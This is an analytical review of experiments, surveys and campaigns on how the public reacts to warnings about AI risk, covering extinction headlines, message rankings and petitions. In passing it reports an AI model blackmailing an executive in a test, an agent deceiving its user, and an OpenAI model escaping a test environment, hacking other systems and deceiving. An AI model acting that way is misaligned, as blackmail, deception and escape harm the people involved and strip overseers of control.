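If many people have only seen AI write emails, an obvious remedy is to show them what else it can do. Supporters of public demonstrations argue that seeing something can convince people who aren't persuaded by a correct explanation. Someone who has never seen a gun might understand the chemistry of gunpowder and still laugh at the idea that a small piece of metal could hurt anyone from across a field, but seeing an apple shot would convince them. On this view, AI demonstrations that failed to persuade were too weak.

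The comparison works well for claims about capability. A bookkeeper who thinks AI can't reconcile accounts will probably change her mind when an agent reconciles hers. It works less well for the catastrophic warnings, because people doubt them for different reasons. Some think very powerful AI is centuries away. Others expect it soon but believe it would be kind, or that people could always switch it off. Others trust companies and governments not to release anything dangerous. Showing people what AI can do addresses only the first of these doubts. No safe demonstration could show an AI system taking over the world, and someone who trusts institutions to prevent a disaster might change their mind only after one happened.

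Demonstrations of AI behaving badly can also be explained away. If an agent deceives its user in a test, a knowledgeable sceptic can point to its instructions and training, say the behaviour was predictable, and conclude that there is nothing to fear. Almost any behaviour looks predictable once someone has explained it. The objection is strongest when the demonstrators told the AI to pursue a harmful goal, because viewers can fairly reply that it did what it was told.

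Supporters reply that demonstrations are meant for people who would be surprised, and that experts who aren't surprised can debate other questions. This is reasonable, but it means a demonstration's value depends on how many people it surprises and how many of those people have any influence. Organisers could measure surprise by asking viewers to write down beforehand what they think the AI will do, which would also make it harder for those who expected it to fail to claim afterwards that the result was obvious.

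Viewers may also suspect a trick, such as a rehearsed task or a hidden human helper. The best protection is to let them choose the task. Ruth could bring a month of her own accounts and plant an error that only she knows about. If the agent found it, she would have better evidence than any video. The organisers would have to show the failures too, because showing only successes would lead viewers to overestimate AI's abilities.

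Demonstrations like these seem worthwhile for economic warnings, because people can see which parts of their work AI does well and ask their employer about the rest. Organisers who hope to increase support for regulation will probably get mixed results, since the workers who became more optimistic after watching ChatGPT also became less supportive of regulation.

A demonstration of helpful office work could make people less receptive to catastrophic warnings. The British participants only improved an email and worked through some texts, and afterward they were less inclined to believe that AI threatens humanity. A demonstration about loss of control would have to show something relevant, such as an agent getting around a restriction its user had set. The experiments on using and watching ChatGPT tested only how people react when AI does what its user wants.

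## Experiments on what a written or spoken warning changes

Most people come across warnings of AI catastrophe in a headline, an article or a talk, without seeing an AI system do anything. A few minutes of reading can make people think AI is more dangerous, usually by a fraction of a point on a five- or seven-point scale. Researchers have almost always measured the change straight away, so they know little about how long it lasts. None seems to have tested whether a warning works better on people who know what AI can do.

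### Headlines about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from the first half of 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in the UK. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent across groups, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

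Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how significant they would be. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. This is about the change that would result if one reader in four raised their rating by one point. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase of 0.31 was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

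Hoes and Gilardi describe this as increased concern, but none of the three ratings measures how worried people are. They are closer to measures of what people believe AI can do. In the popular explanation, people already hold such beliefs when they hear a warning, whereas here the warning itself changed them. This doesn't show that readers now thought AI was smarter, though, because on the capability question they rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a problem, which mixes ability with likelihood. The researchers noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions.

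In the third experiment, participants thought AI was less capable of causing a catastrophe than of causing present harms, and less likely to do so. They rated the two as about equally significant, which is odd because the catastrophe involves the end of humanity. Perhaps many people gave both a high score, or found it hard to rate the impact of something they didn't expect to happen.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

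Hoes and Gilardi wanted to test a common objection to catastrophic warnings about AI. A 2023 *Nature* editorial argued against talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the editorial called fearmongering about existential risk unconstructive.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the objection that talk of existential risk distracts from the harms AI causes today. According to this objection, such talk increases hype and investment in AI and gives more prominence to technology executives, some of whom want to regulate themselves, and these effects draw attention away from current harms. Each step is open to doubt. The success of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear, and more investment in AI doesn't have to mean less attention to its harms. The argument about executives is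 stronger, since a company that resists regulation while promising to police itself could well divert attention from current problems.

The experiments tested a simpler version of the claim, that reading about extinction makes people take bias or job losses less seriously, and most of the results are evidence against it.

| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of present harms | First test | June 2024 |
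|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Their impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |

Only the rise of 0.18 was significant after the correction for multiple tests. The fall of 0.42, the one result that supports the objection, narrowly missed significance and did not reappear in the larger June experiment. Gilardi concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public discussion shouldn't be "either-or".

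That conclusion is reasonable for individual readers, but it doesn't settle the argument about institutions. A person can raise one rating without lowering another, but newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result leaves open how the warnings affect funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. If an editor drops a story about a faulty welfare algorithm to make room for one about extinction, fewer people learn about the algorithm, even if readers care about such problems as much as before.

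The warnings don't seem to have taken up much of the news, at least until recently. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) used a language model to categorize the AI risks in a large collection of news coverage, and existential risks made up about 3.5 percent. This count predates the burst of warnings in 2026 and doesn't measure how ministers or research funders spend their time, where the objection is strongest.

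### Changing the vocabulary or the content

Some critics blame public misunderstanding of AI on the words people use to describe it. Saying that a chatbot "hallucinates", for instance, may suggest that it perceives things. These critics recommend language that doesn't make AI sound human. If the wording does cause the misunderstanding, changing it should change what readers believe.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this on 815 Americans without a background in computer science. Most participants read seven or eight pages of neutral explanation, either about language models or about the recommendation systems that suggest films and products. Half of these readers got a version with human-like language, in which a model "thinks" or "decides". The other half got the same text with those phrases replaced. For example,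 "the model thinks about the problem" might become "the model processes the problem". Participants had to pass a reading test, so the results exclude people who skimmed.

The researchers compared the two versions using Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the results are if the wording has an effect than if it has none, or the reverse. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this method can provide evidence that an effect is absent. For 12 of the 13 outcomes, the results were about 4 to 9 times more probable if wording made no difference, which is moderate evidence by the usual convention. For example, among people who read about language models, opinions of AI's effect on society improved by 0.13 points on a five-point scale with either wording. The result for the remaining outcome, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive.

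Another 97 people read a text about severe dangers. It combined excerpts from a white paper on catastrophic risk, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an account of a test in which Anthropic's Claude tried to blackmail an executive. Their average rating of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85. A Bayes factor of about 147,000 makes it almost certain that the change was real, but the fall of 0.40 is below the half point that the researchers had set as a small but meaningful effect. Ratings rose slightly among readers of the neutral texts, so the gap between the two changes is about half a point.

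Confidence in safety testing also fell among readers of the warning, from 2.17 to 1.85. The warning about catastrophe did not change their views on whether AI will replace human workers, and the evidence favours no effect by a factor of 7.

The results on loss of control are harder to interpret because the researchers used different statements before and after. The earlier statements were mild, such as that AI can influence people's opinions, while the later ones were more extreme, such as that people may become unable to turn off advanced AI. This is presumably why agreement fell in every group.

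| What participants read | Change in agreement that people may lose control of AI |
|---|---|
| Warning of severe dangers | −0.14 |
| Language models, human-like wording | −0.29 |
| Language models, neutral wording | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, neutral wording | −0.69 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | −0.75 |

The topic of the text seems to have mattered much more than the wording. Hou and colleagues did not test these differences between topics, and one of the later statements, that AI may act in ways nobody fully understands, closely matched an article in the language-model texts. But the order makes sense, because it is harder to fear losing control of a system that recommends films.

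Organisations that want the public to judge the warnings better therefore have little reason to start by changing the vocabulary. The researchers acknowledge that years of human-like language might still have an effect that 38 minutes in a survey can't reveal. Most of their participants had also used chatbots, which talk like people regardless of how journalists describe them. In a German experiment with 862 people, however, machine-like wording in an article made readers trust AI more. Critics who think human-like language inflates trust would have expected the opposite.

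Explaining what AI is may have more effect than replacing the words used for it. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes tests of several definitions, in which only 21 percent of participants said their understanding of AI had changed. But the two best definitions taught more people that AI detects patterns in data, and fewer people then described it as sentient or conscious.

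### Articles about benefits and harms

In May 2024 Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen showed Americans one of two invented news articles of about 400 words. One described how AI could improve diagnoses, make work more efficient and provide personal tutoring. The other covered the same areas but stressed the harms, such as students never learning to write. About 850 people read each article, and a control group of 1,330 saw only a brief definition of AI.

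The article about harms lowered people's expectations of AI's effects by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, while the one about benefits raised them by 0.40. The pattern was similar when the researchers asked whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. The article about harms may have had about twice the effect because people had heard less about harms than benefits, or because it is easier to imagine losing something than gaining it.

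An earlier American experiment by Bingaman and colleagues found much smaller effects from a single sentence. Support for developing AI was 58 percent among people who read no message, 59 percent among those who read a positive one and 55 percent among those who read that AI "could spell the end of humanity". The two warnings differed in subject as well as length, because the longer article described familiar harms in detail while the single sentence mentioned an unfamiliar one. A fair comparison would need a detailed article about extinction and an equally detailed one about schools and hospitals.

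The article about harms also made people slightly more likely to think that science creates new problems instead of solving old ones. That could hurt campaigners, because many of the people who issue the catastrophic warnings are scientists. All these effects may be inflated, because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to skip, so the readers who remained may have been more attentive than the control group.

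Battiston and colleagues tested warnings about jobs on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read either no statement or a fictional political statement about automation and AI that was pessimistic, optimistic or balanced. The pessimistic statement raised the share who gave job losses as a reason for their views on policy by 12.1 percentage points, and the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 points. The optimistic statement lowered each share by about 3 points.

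The balanced statement is closer to what people ordinarily hear, which is a mix of warnings and promises, and it still raised demand for intervention by 4 points. A warning about jobs apparently keeps more than half of its effect when the same speaker also mentions the benefits. The pessimistic statement had more influence on people who had started out positive about the technology, who were among those most in need of persuading. Experiments with petitions address whether people then act on such warnings.

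### An evening at Harvard

Attendees' median estimate of existential risk rose from 50 to 70 percent after the event at Harvard in March 2026, a far bigger increase than in any of the survey experiments. The increase was this large partly because attendees chose from seven ranges, and the median answer moved from "40 to 60 percent" to the next range up, "60 to 80 percent". The mean rose by only about 6 points, and most attendees gave the same answer before and after.

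At the evening event studied in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk. He also had a longer conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Soares and Kestin wrote the paper themselves. They asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so someone who expects governments to step in could put the risk at 70 percent and still think that humanity will probably survive.

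People who knew little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 percentage points on average, those with moderate knowledge by 10, and those who had read a great deal by 3. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Confidence in their answers also rose most among people who knew little, by 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

One would expect this pattern if the arguments were new to some attendees and familiar to others. But the organisers asked about prior knowledge only after the event. Attendees who had just heard several surprising arguments might well have decided that they had known less than they thought, which would produce some of the same pattern. They may also have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had come to hear, even in an anonymous poll.

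The audience was very unusual. Before Soares spoke, half of it put the risk at roughly 50 percent or more, compared with a median of 5 percent among AI researchers. There was also no comparison group to show how much of the change came from answering the same question twice in one evening. The event is decent evidence that an hour of argument can change the views of interested newcomers, but very weak evidence about people with no interest in AI.

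### Telling people that it will happen soon

If people ignore warnings because the danger seems far away, an earlier date should worry them more. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in March 2024 with forecasts of job losses. They had 2,440 American adults read either no forecast or one that AI would replace workers by 2026, 2030 or 2060 (UC Merced, *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, 2025).

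Reading any forecast made people somewhat more concerned about unemployment caused by technology, but the earlier dates did not worry them more than the later ones or increase their support for a universal basic income, job retraining or limits on automation. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more believable.

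Participants hardly changed their own estimates of when the job losses would come, so most of them probably didn't believe the early dates. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to hearing that AI will take jobs soon, and doesn't show what they would do if they believed it. Their doubts about 2026 were sensible, since mass replacement of software engineers, teachers and nurses has not happened as of December 2026. Someone who names a date too early also gives people a reason to ignore the next warning.

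Another study (Choi, 2023) found that people saw more risk in AI when they read about its effects in the near future than in the distant future. The two results may conflict because of the wording, or because a vague "near future" is easier to accept than a specific year. Neither study varied the date of a catastrophe, so they are relevant to Amodei's forecast about jobs but not to the warnings of extinction.

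### The missing experiment

If people discount warnings because they underestimate AI, as the popular explanation holds, then correcting the underestimate first should make a warning more effective. Researchers could test this directly with four groups: one sees accurate evidence of what current AI can do and then reads a warning, one sees only the evidence, one reads only the warning, and one gets neither. They would then compare how much the warning raises concern with and without the evidence.

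No published experiment seems to have done this, so the central claim that a low opinion of AI weakens the warnings remains untested. Several studies contain part of the design. Battiston and colleagues measured what people knew about AI before showing them the statements, but did not correct their mistakes. The FrameWorks Institute changed some people's understanding of AI but did not then warn them. The registered study *Anticipating AI*, scheduled to run until September 2026, covers beliefs about technological progress, but its subject is how they affect people's decisions about what to learn.

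Hou and colleagues come closest to showing how evidence of capability affects people without a warning. Their texts on language models included OpenAI's 2024 announcement of a model whose answers on difficult tests were comparable to those of PhD students. Readers became slightly more positive about AI. This resembles the British experiment in which people worried less after using ChatGPT, and it suggests that evidence of capability alone doesn't frighten people. The study can't show whether reading the texts would have made a later warning more effective.

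The full experiment would have to be large, because detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many participants as detecting a single effect of the same size. Researchers would also have to check that the evidence had changed what people believed, since Menon and Zhang's early dates mostly failed to do so. They should use separate warnings about jobs and about catastrophe, since the evidence might strengthen one and not the other.

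### How long the effects last

All these experiments measured beliefs within the same survey or on the same evening. The effect of five headlines might fade within hours. People in experiments also read more carefully than they would at home, without other stories interrupting them. The best evidence of a longer-lasting effect comes from the Mechanical Turk experiment, where the effect of reading comments about AI lasted for days. But the workers were paid to rate those comments, which probably made them think harder about the content than most news readers do.

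Repeated warnings could have an effect that a single one doesn't. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes five surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, which wants more people to know about that risk. Each time, it asked roughly 300 Americans, without mentioning AI, to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years.

| Survey | Named AI, robots or computers |
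|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| 2026 | 34% |

The samples came from Prolific, so the share among the whole public is probably lower. The rise is more reliable than the level. It is too large to be chance, but the surveys don't show whether it came from warnings, better AI, or news about AI systems misbehaving.

Pew's measure of general concern about AI hardly moved over most of the same period, but the two questions measure different things. Years of warnings may have led more people to think of AI when someone mentions extinction, without making the public as a whole more uneasy about AI in daily life.

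## Tests of which messages move people to act

When Americans have to choose between warnings about AI, they find those about jobs and children more compelling than those about human extinction. Some campaigners conclude that they should talk about present harms first, but people can find a message compelling without acting on it. In one experiment with more than 11,000 people, about 43 percent said they would sign a petition on AI, but only about 3 percent did.

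### Choosing between 18 messages

In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. They wrote three messages for each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

They used a method called maximum difference scaling, in which people see a few messages at a time and pick the most and the least compelling. Suppose Ruth sees these four invented messages:

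- AI could put you and your neighbours out of work.
- Chatbots are becoming our children's closest friends.
- AI could wipe out humanity.
- AI will make a few billionaires even richer.

Suppose a participant sees four messages, about children, jobs, billionaires and humanity, and picks the one about children as most compelling and the one about humanity as least. Those two choices show how she ranks five of the six possible pairs. She finds the message about children more compelling than the other three, and the messages about jobs and billionaires more compelling than the one about humanity. Her choices don't show how she ranks jobs against billionaires. Each participant answered 15 such questions, each with four randomly chosen messages, so they saw each message about three times. A simple way to score a message is to count how often people picked it as most compelling, subtract how often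 they picked it as least compelling, and divide by how often they saw it.

People who rate messages one at a time often give nearly all of them high marks. Making them choose between messages prevents this, but someone shown four messages then has to name one as the least compelling even if all four would get her to sign a petition, or if none would. If the message about jobs would persuade 45 people in 100 to sign and the one about extinction 40, the ranking could be the same as if the extinction message persuaded nobody, so a message that comes last can still be useful.

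Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did very well. Weapons of mass destruction scored modestly, and existential risk came last. According to the abstract, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked last or second-to-last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Each theme had only three messages, so one weak message could pull down its score. Mental health did poorly largely because of a message about an AI therapist that made someone "doubt what's even real anymore". Without it, the theme's average score was zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as most compelling about as often as least compelling. A better message about extinction might likewise have changed that theme's position. Swayable's *Six insights for building winning campaigns in 2026* advises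 campaigners not to drop an issue just because their first messages on it test badly, on the grounds that the best ads can persuade on any topic. Swayable sells message tests, so it has an interest in recommending more of them, but the advice fits these results.

The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They had an interest in the result, because they argue that campaigns should begin with harms close to people's lives and present the test as validation of that argument. They also wrote the messages, though they kept them similar in length.

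A bigger problem is that people may not know what would move them. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes research in which people said gentle, polite climate messages would motivate them. When the researchers tested messages on 350,000 people, urgent instructions and pictures of floods close to home worked better. Trippenbach and colleagues' participants were also predicting their own behaviour, and nobody checked whether they were right.

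Even the winning theme, jobs, may not lead to political action. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own job as a political matter. They thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Someone who thinks this way might find the jobs message the most compelling of the 18 and respond by retraining rather than taking political action.

Drawing on Seismic's five-country survey, Trippenbach and colleagues recommend as one audience avid AI users who are unusually worried about their jobs. These users were twice as likely as the average respondent to say that AI could soon do almost everything they do at work, which fits the idea that people take warnings more seriously when they think AI is capable. But they mostly have white-collar jobs, often technical ones, and were already much more likely than other people to join protests, so their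 readiness to act may have little to do with AI.

### Promising to sign a petition

Battiston and colleagues came closer to measuring action. In their experiment with optimistic, balanced and pessimistic political statements about AI, participants could afterwards choose one of three matching petitions on Change.org or say that they didn't want to sign any. Those who chose a petition got a link to it at the end of the survey.

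The table shows how each statement changed people's answers, in percentage points, compared with reading no statement.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition | United States | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 | −5.1 | −1.4 | −1.9 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 | −5.1 | −2.2 | −3.0 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.8 | +2.4 | +1.2 | −0.7 |

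The last three columns break down willingness to sign by country. Only the optimistic and balanced statements made people less willing to sign, although the abstract says more broadly that "politicizing AI" makes people less willing to mobilise. The pessimistic statement did not significantly affect willingness to sign, even though it increased demand for intervention the most. The declines were statistically significant only in the United States, but the estimates for Germany and Italy also show declines, and the differences between the countries were not significant.

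People who read the balanced statement wanted more political intervention but were less willing to sign a petition. Across the three countries, the drop was mainly in willingness to sign the optimistic petition, which does not hurt efforts to warn the public. In the United States, though, the balanced statement also reduced willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 4.4 points. Perhaps readers who had just heard both sides were less sure which petition to support. Each statement also included a politician's promise to act, which may have made a petition seem less necessary.

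Only about one in fourteen of the people who said they would sign did so. Of those who signed, 52 percent chose the balanced petition, 36 percent the pessimistic one and 12 percent the optimistic one. The researchers had wanted to offer the link as soon as people chose a petition, but the polling company didn't allow it, and some enthusiasm may have faded by the end of the survey. The researchers added about 30 fake signatures to each petition in each country so that the first real signers wouldn't worry about being identified.

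The researchers couldn't match signatures on Change.org to the statements people had read. The experiment therefore shows how the statements changed people's intentions, but not which statement, if any, got more people to sign. Because few of those intentions led to a signature, a three-point change in willingness could correspond to almost no change in signatures.

The effect on policy views didn't last either. About two months later, 2,991 of the participants answered a second survey, and the groups that had read different statements no longer differed in how much intervention they wanted. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the American election and the German government had fallen, which gave people other political news to think about.

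The weak effect on petitions may not hold for older people. Among participants over 65, the pessimistic statement raised willingness to sign by almost 7 points. The researchers compared many subgroups, so this could be due to chance, but Trippenbach and colleagues also found that people aged 65 and over responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children. Most people that age don't work, so they are presumably worried about their children and grandchildren.

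### Jobs, extinction and electricity bills in Britain

A British trial in March 2026 ranked the harms differently. The research group Social Change Lab tested how different AI harms affected the willingness of 3,467 adults to act. The forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, by a technology founder who wants campaigns to lead with present harms, reports the results as an index on which environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

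The researchers probably set the strongest harm at 100, in which case a score of 14 does not mean that 14 percent of people would act. Still, extinction came last in both the British trial and the American test. Jobs did much worse in the British trial, but the two lists of harms differed. Trippenbach and colleagues included no environmental messages, and the British trial didn't cover children's relationships with AI companions.

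By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. That is far more than the 3 percent in Battiston and colleagues' study, though the petitions, countries and years differed. Signing probably depends a good deal on what people have just read and how easy it is to sign, and campaigners can influence both.

Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the trial, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. People were also more willing to act against harms happening now and on behalf of others they felt responsible for. If anger matters more than fear, Quinnipiac's question about how concerned people are may be a poor guide to what they will do. For example, someone might take no action on human survival despite being very concerned about it, but sign a petition out of anger over their electricity bill.

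In its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab acknowledged the main weakness of such research, which is that messages that work in a controlled test may fail to mobilise people in real life.

### A real incident in place of executives' warnings

People have to find a catastrophic warning plausible before they can act on it. In July and August 2026, the American research firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It used dial tests, in which participants listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about it from moment to moment.

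The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Between the two rounds, the full extent of an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face came to light. An OpenAI model had escaped the company's closed test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. The second script described this incident instead of quoting the executives.

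Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the new script had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that catastrophic risks no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering. Participants began to mention films such as *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The films may have helped in these groups because people now had a real event to compare them with, although Trippenbach and colleagues worry that such films make an AI takeover seem like fantasy.

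This seems to be the closest anyone has come to the missing experiment, in which people see evidence about AI before they hear a warning. It gives the popular explanation some support, since conservatives who had rejected the warning took it more seriously once they knew what an AI model had done. But besides the model's capability, the incident showed it doing something its makers had not intended and a company failing to contain it. Someone who already thought AI was very capable could have been just as shocked.

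The design can't separate the effect of the incident from the effects of the other changes. The second script also included an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts. It doesn't say how many people took part or who paid for the research, and no sponsor appears to have come forward. It calls one script "pro-safety" and the other "opposition", which suggests that the client favours regulation.

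A focus group also hears the story without the arguments that usually surround it. *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria* (2026), in the conservative Daily Wire, accepted that the incident was real but mocked the former Anthropic employee who cited it on television. Conservatives who first hear about the incident from such a source may react quite differently from focus group participants. In Congress, however, the incident helped produce a bipartisan bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. *AI #179 Part 2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the Democrat Ted Lieu citing the incident when he and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill.

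The two rankings in which extinction came last are from October 2025 and March 2026, before the incident was known. Messages about extinction might do better now, particularly if they describe the incident. Nobody seems to have repeated either test.

Executives may also be a special case among messengers. In an experiment on AI's energy use, Brodeur found that negative messages increased support for regulation and that it hardly mattered whether they came from a scientist or a journalist, neither of whom was selling the product.

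### The case for starting with present harms

Campaigners were arguing about strategy well before most of these tests. *AI in on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) describes a small movement divided between people who work on present harms and people who prioritize the risk of extinction. The first group wants to start with what people already experience. AI Now Institute's *Facing a Changing Industry, AI Activists Rethink Their Strategy* argues that AI has to matter to people as part of their material lives, rather than as "this abstract tech thing over there".

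Protests against data centers seem to support this view. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* counts more than 800 community groups in 49 US states that oppose them. In one Pennsylvania town, a petition with just over 1,800 signatures stopped a project. Around the same time, PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, held its largest protest ever in London, and about 300 people came.

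The comparison is limited evidence about which message draws more people, because the two causes also differ in their goals. People in the Pennsylvania town opposed a specific building, and officials nearby could refuse permission for it, while PauseAI wants governments to halt a global industry. A clear and achievable goal might raise turnout whether a protest is about extinction or electricity prices.

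The main argument for this strategy is that rules made for small harms can also protect against large ones. Trippenbach and colleagues give the example of suicides linked to chatbots, which could lead to mandatory safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. All of these would also be useful against catastrophic risks. A parent can campaign for them because of what happened to her son, without having an opinion on human extinction.

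The forum post describes a similar case in Britain, where the death of the teenager Molly Russell, and her father's campaign about the harmful content Instagram had shown her, helped bring about the Online Safety Act. The government later extended the act to AI chatbots. The post's author thinks that narrow harms can lead to broad rules for frontier models too, but calls this unproven.

In Engagious' first round, participants supported all six policies described to them, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. The policies included government tests of AI systems, mandatory reports of worrying incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies. If people will support such rules because they worry about jobs and children, campaigners may not need to convince them of the risk of extinction first.

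But progress on one harm doesn't automatically spread to others. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that their strategy could stall at age limits for chatbots or symbolic bans. In a 2025 article in Waging Nonviolence, a member of Social Change Lab observed that protests against specific harms, such as wrongful arrests based on facial recognition, had remained scattered and not grown into a movement about larger risks. The members of a coalition built on present harms may also want different things. Qureshi, summarising an interview about such a coalition for 80,000 Hours, lists labour unions worried about jobs, social conservatives alarmed by AI companions and environmentalists fighting data centers. People who work on AI safety are split over whether these concerns distract from the biggest risks.

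### The case for stating the largest risk plainly

If a campaigner thinks AI could kill everyone but talks only about electricity bills because that works better, she misleads people about why she wants their support. Suppose she recruits Ruth to the campaign against the local data center, and the developer then offers to pay for cheaper electricity in the area. Ruth would reasonably think she had won and stop campaigning. She would never have had the chance to decide whether the campaigner's larger fear was justified.

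Leaving out the largest risk also makes it harder to argue for strong measures. Present harms may be enough to justify audits and incident reports, but chatbots giving teenagers bad advice would be a strange reason to halt the development of stronger models worldwide. If such a halt is necessary, people have to know why, or they will judge it by the smaller harms and find it excessive.

A campaign about children also carries a practical risk if its purpose is to recruit people who would not respond to talk of extinction. If reporters discovered that purpose, critics could call the concern for children fake. Three in four Americans already have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Campaigners need to avoid similar distrust, especially if they ask people to believe extraordinary warnings of catastrophe.

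Supporters of plain speaking also question whether they need to persuade the average person. The activist Guido Reichstadter told UnHerd that his campaign is "not necessarily about reaching everybody" but about finding enough people who are willing to push back. A message that most people rank last might still persuade a few to volunteer, and average rankings would not show this. Politicians are another small audience. ControlAI, an advocacy group with three full-time staff, talked openly about catastrophic risk and persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to support AI safety measures publicly. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* praises this work and objects only to using the same message on the public.

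American states have also passed laws on the largest risks from AI without a mass movement against extinction. According to the same post, California now requires frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and New York and Illinois have since passed related laws. Trippenbach and colleagues think that adequate rules require large-scale public pressure. If these laws are adequate, they are evidence against that view, but none of them requires an independent test before a company releases a model.

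Extreme dangers have moved the public before. *Effective AI Outreach* cites the campaigns against nuclear weapons, which helped turn the abstract fear of nuclear war into pressure for treaties. Plain warnings about AI can also reach huge audiences now. Jacob Coxon's resignation post passed 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026). But viewing a post takes no effort and is even further from action than promising to sign a petition.

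Much of the disagreement depends on whether "starting with present harms" means mentioning them first or mentioning only them. The objection about misleading people applies mainly to leaving out the other risks. The script Engagious recommends begins with jobs, data centers and harm to children, then moves to the OpenAI incident and then to an explicit claim that AI by itself could threaten humanity. Someone who hears all of it knows what the speaker fears and can reject any part. The order could still mislead if a speaker who privately worries almost entirely about extinction spends ten minutes on jobs and ten seconds on extinction. She could avoid that by saying which risk worries her most.

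None of these studies seems to have compared different orders of the same content. Engagious expected present harms to give the speaker credibility for the larger claims, and put them first in both rounds. Its results therefore don't show whether listeners would have been just as persuaded if the speaker had begun with the incident.

The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing Social Implications of AI Toolkit* (2026) treats two stories about AI as unproductive: that its progress is inevitable, and that it is an autonomous force threatening jobs and humanity. It advises campaigners to explain that people make AI, that existing power structures shape it, and that the public can therefore influence it. The advice is based on research with 8,255 people in the United States, including survey experiments.

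This approach suits economic warnings well, because employers and governments decide how to use AI at work. It may also prompt action, since people are more likely to act if they think someone can still make a different decision. It is less suitable for warnings about loss of control. A campaigner can truthfully say that people are choosing to build dangerous systems, but the central point of the warning is that such a system could act against everyone's wishes, including its developer's.

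## How public warnings were received, 2023 to 2026

Outside an experiment, a warning competes with other news, and nobody can observe what people would have thought without it. Its reception can still show who is listened to, how critics reply and whether legislators respond. Four prominent warnings since 2023 came from a group of scientists and executives, the head of a leading AI company, the head of a small one, and a young researcher who resigned. The launch of GPT-5 gave many people a reason to dismiss such warnings.

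### One sentence about extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

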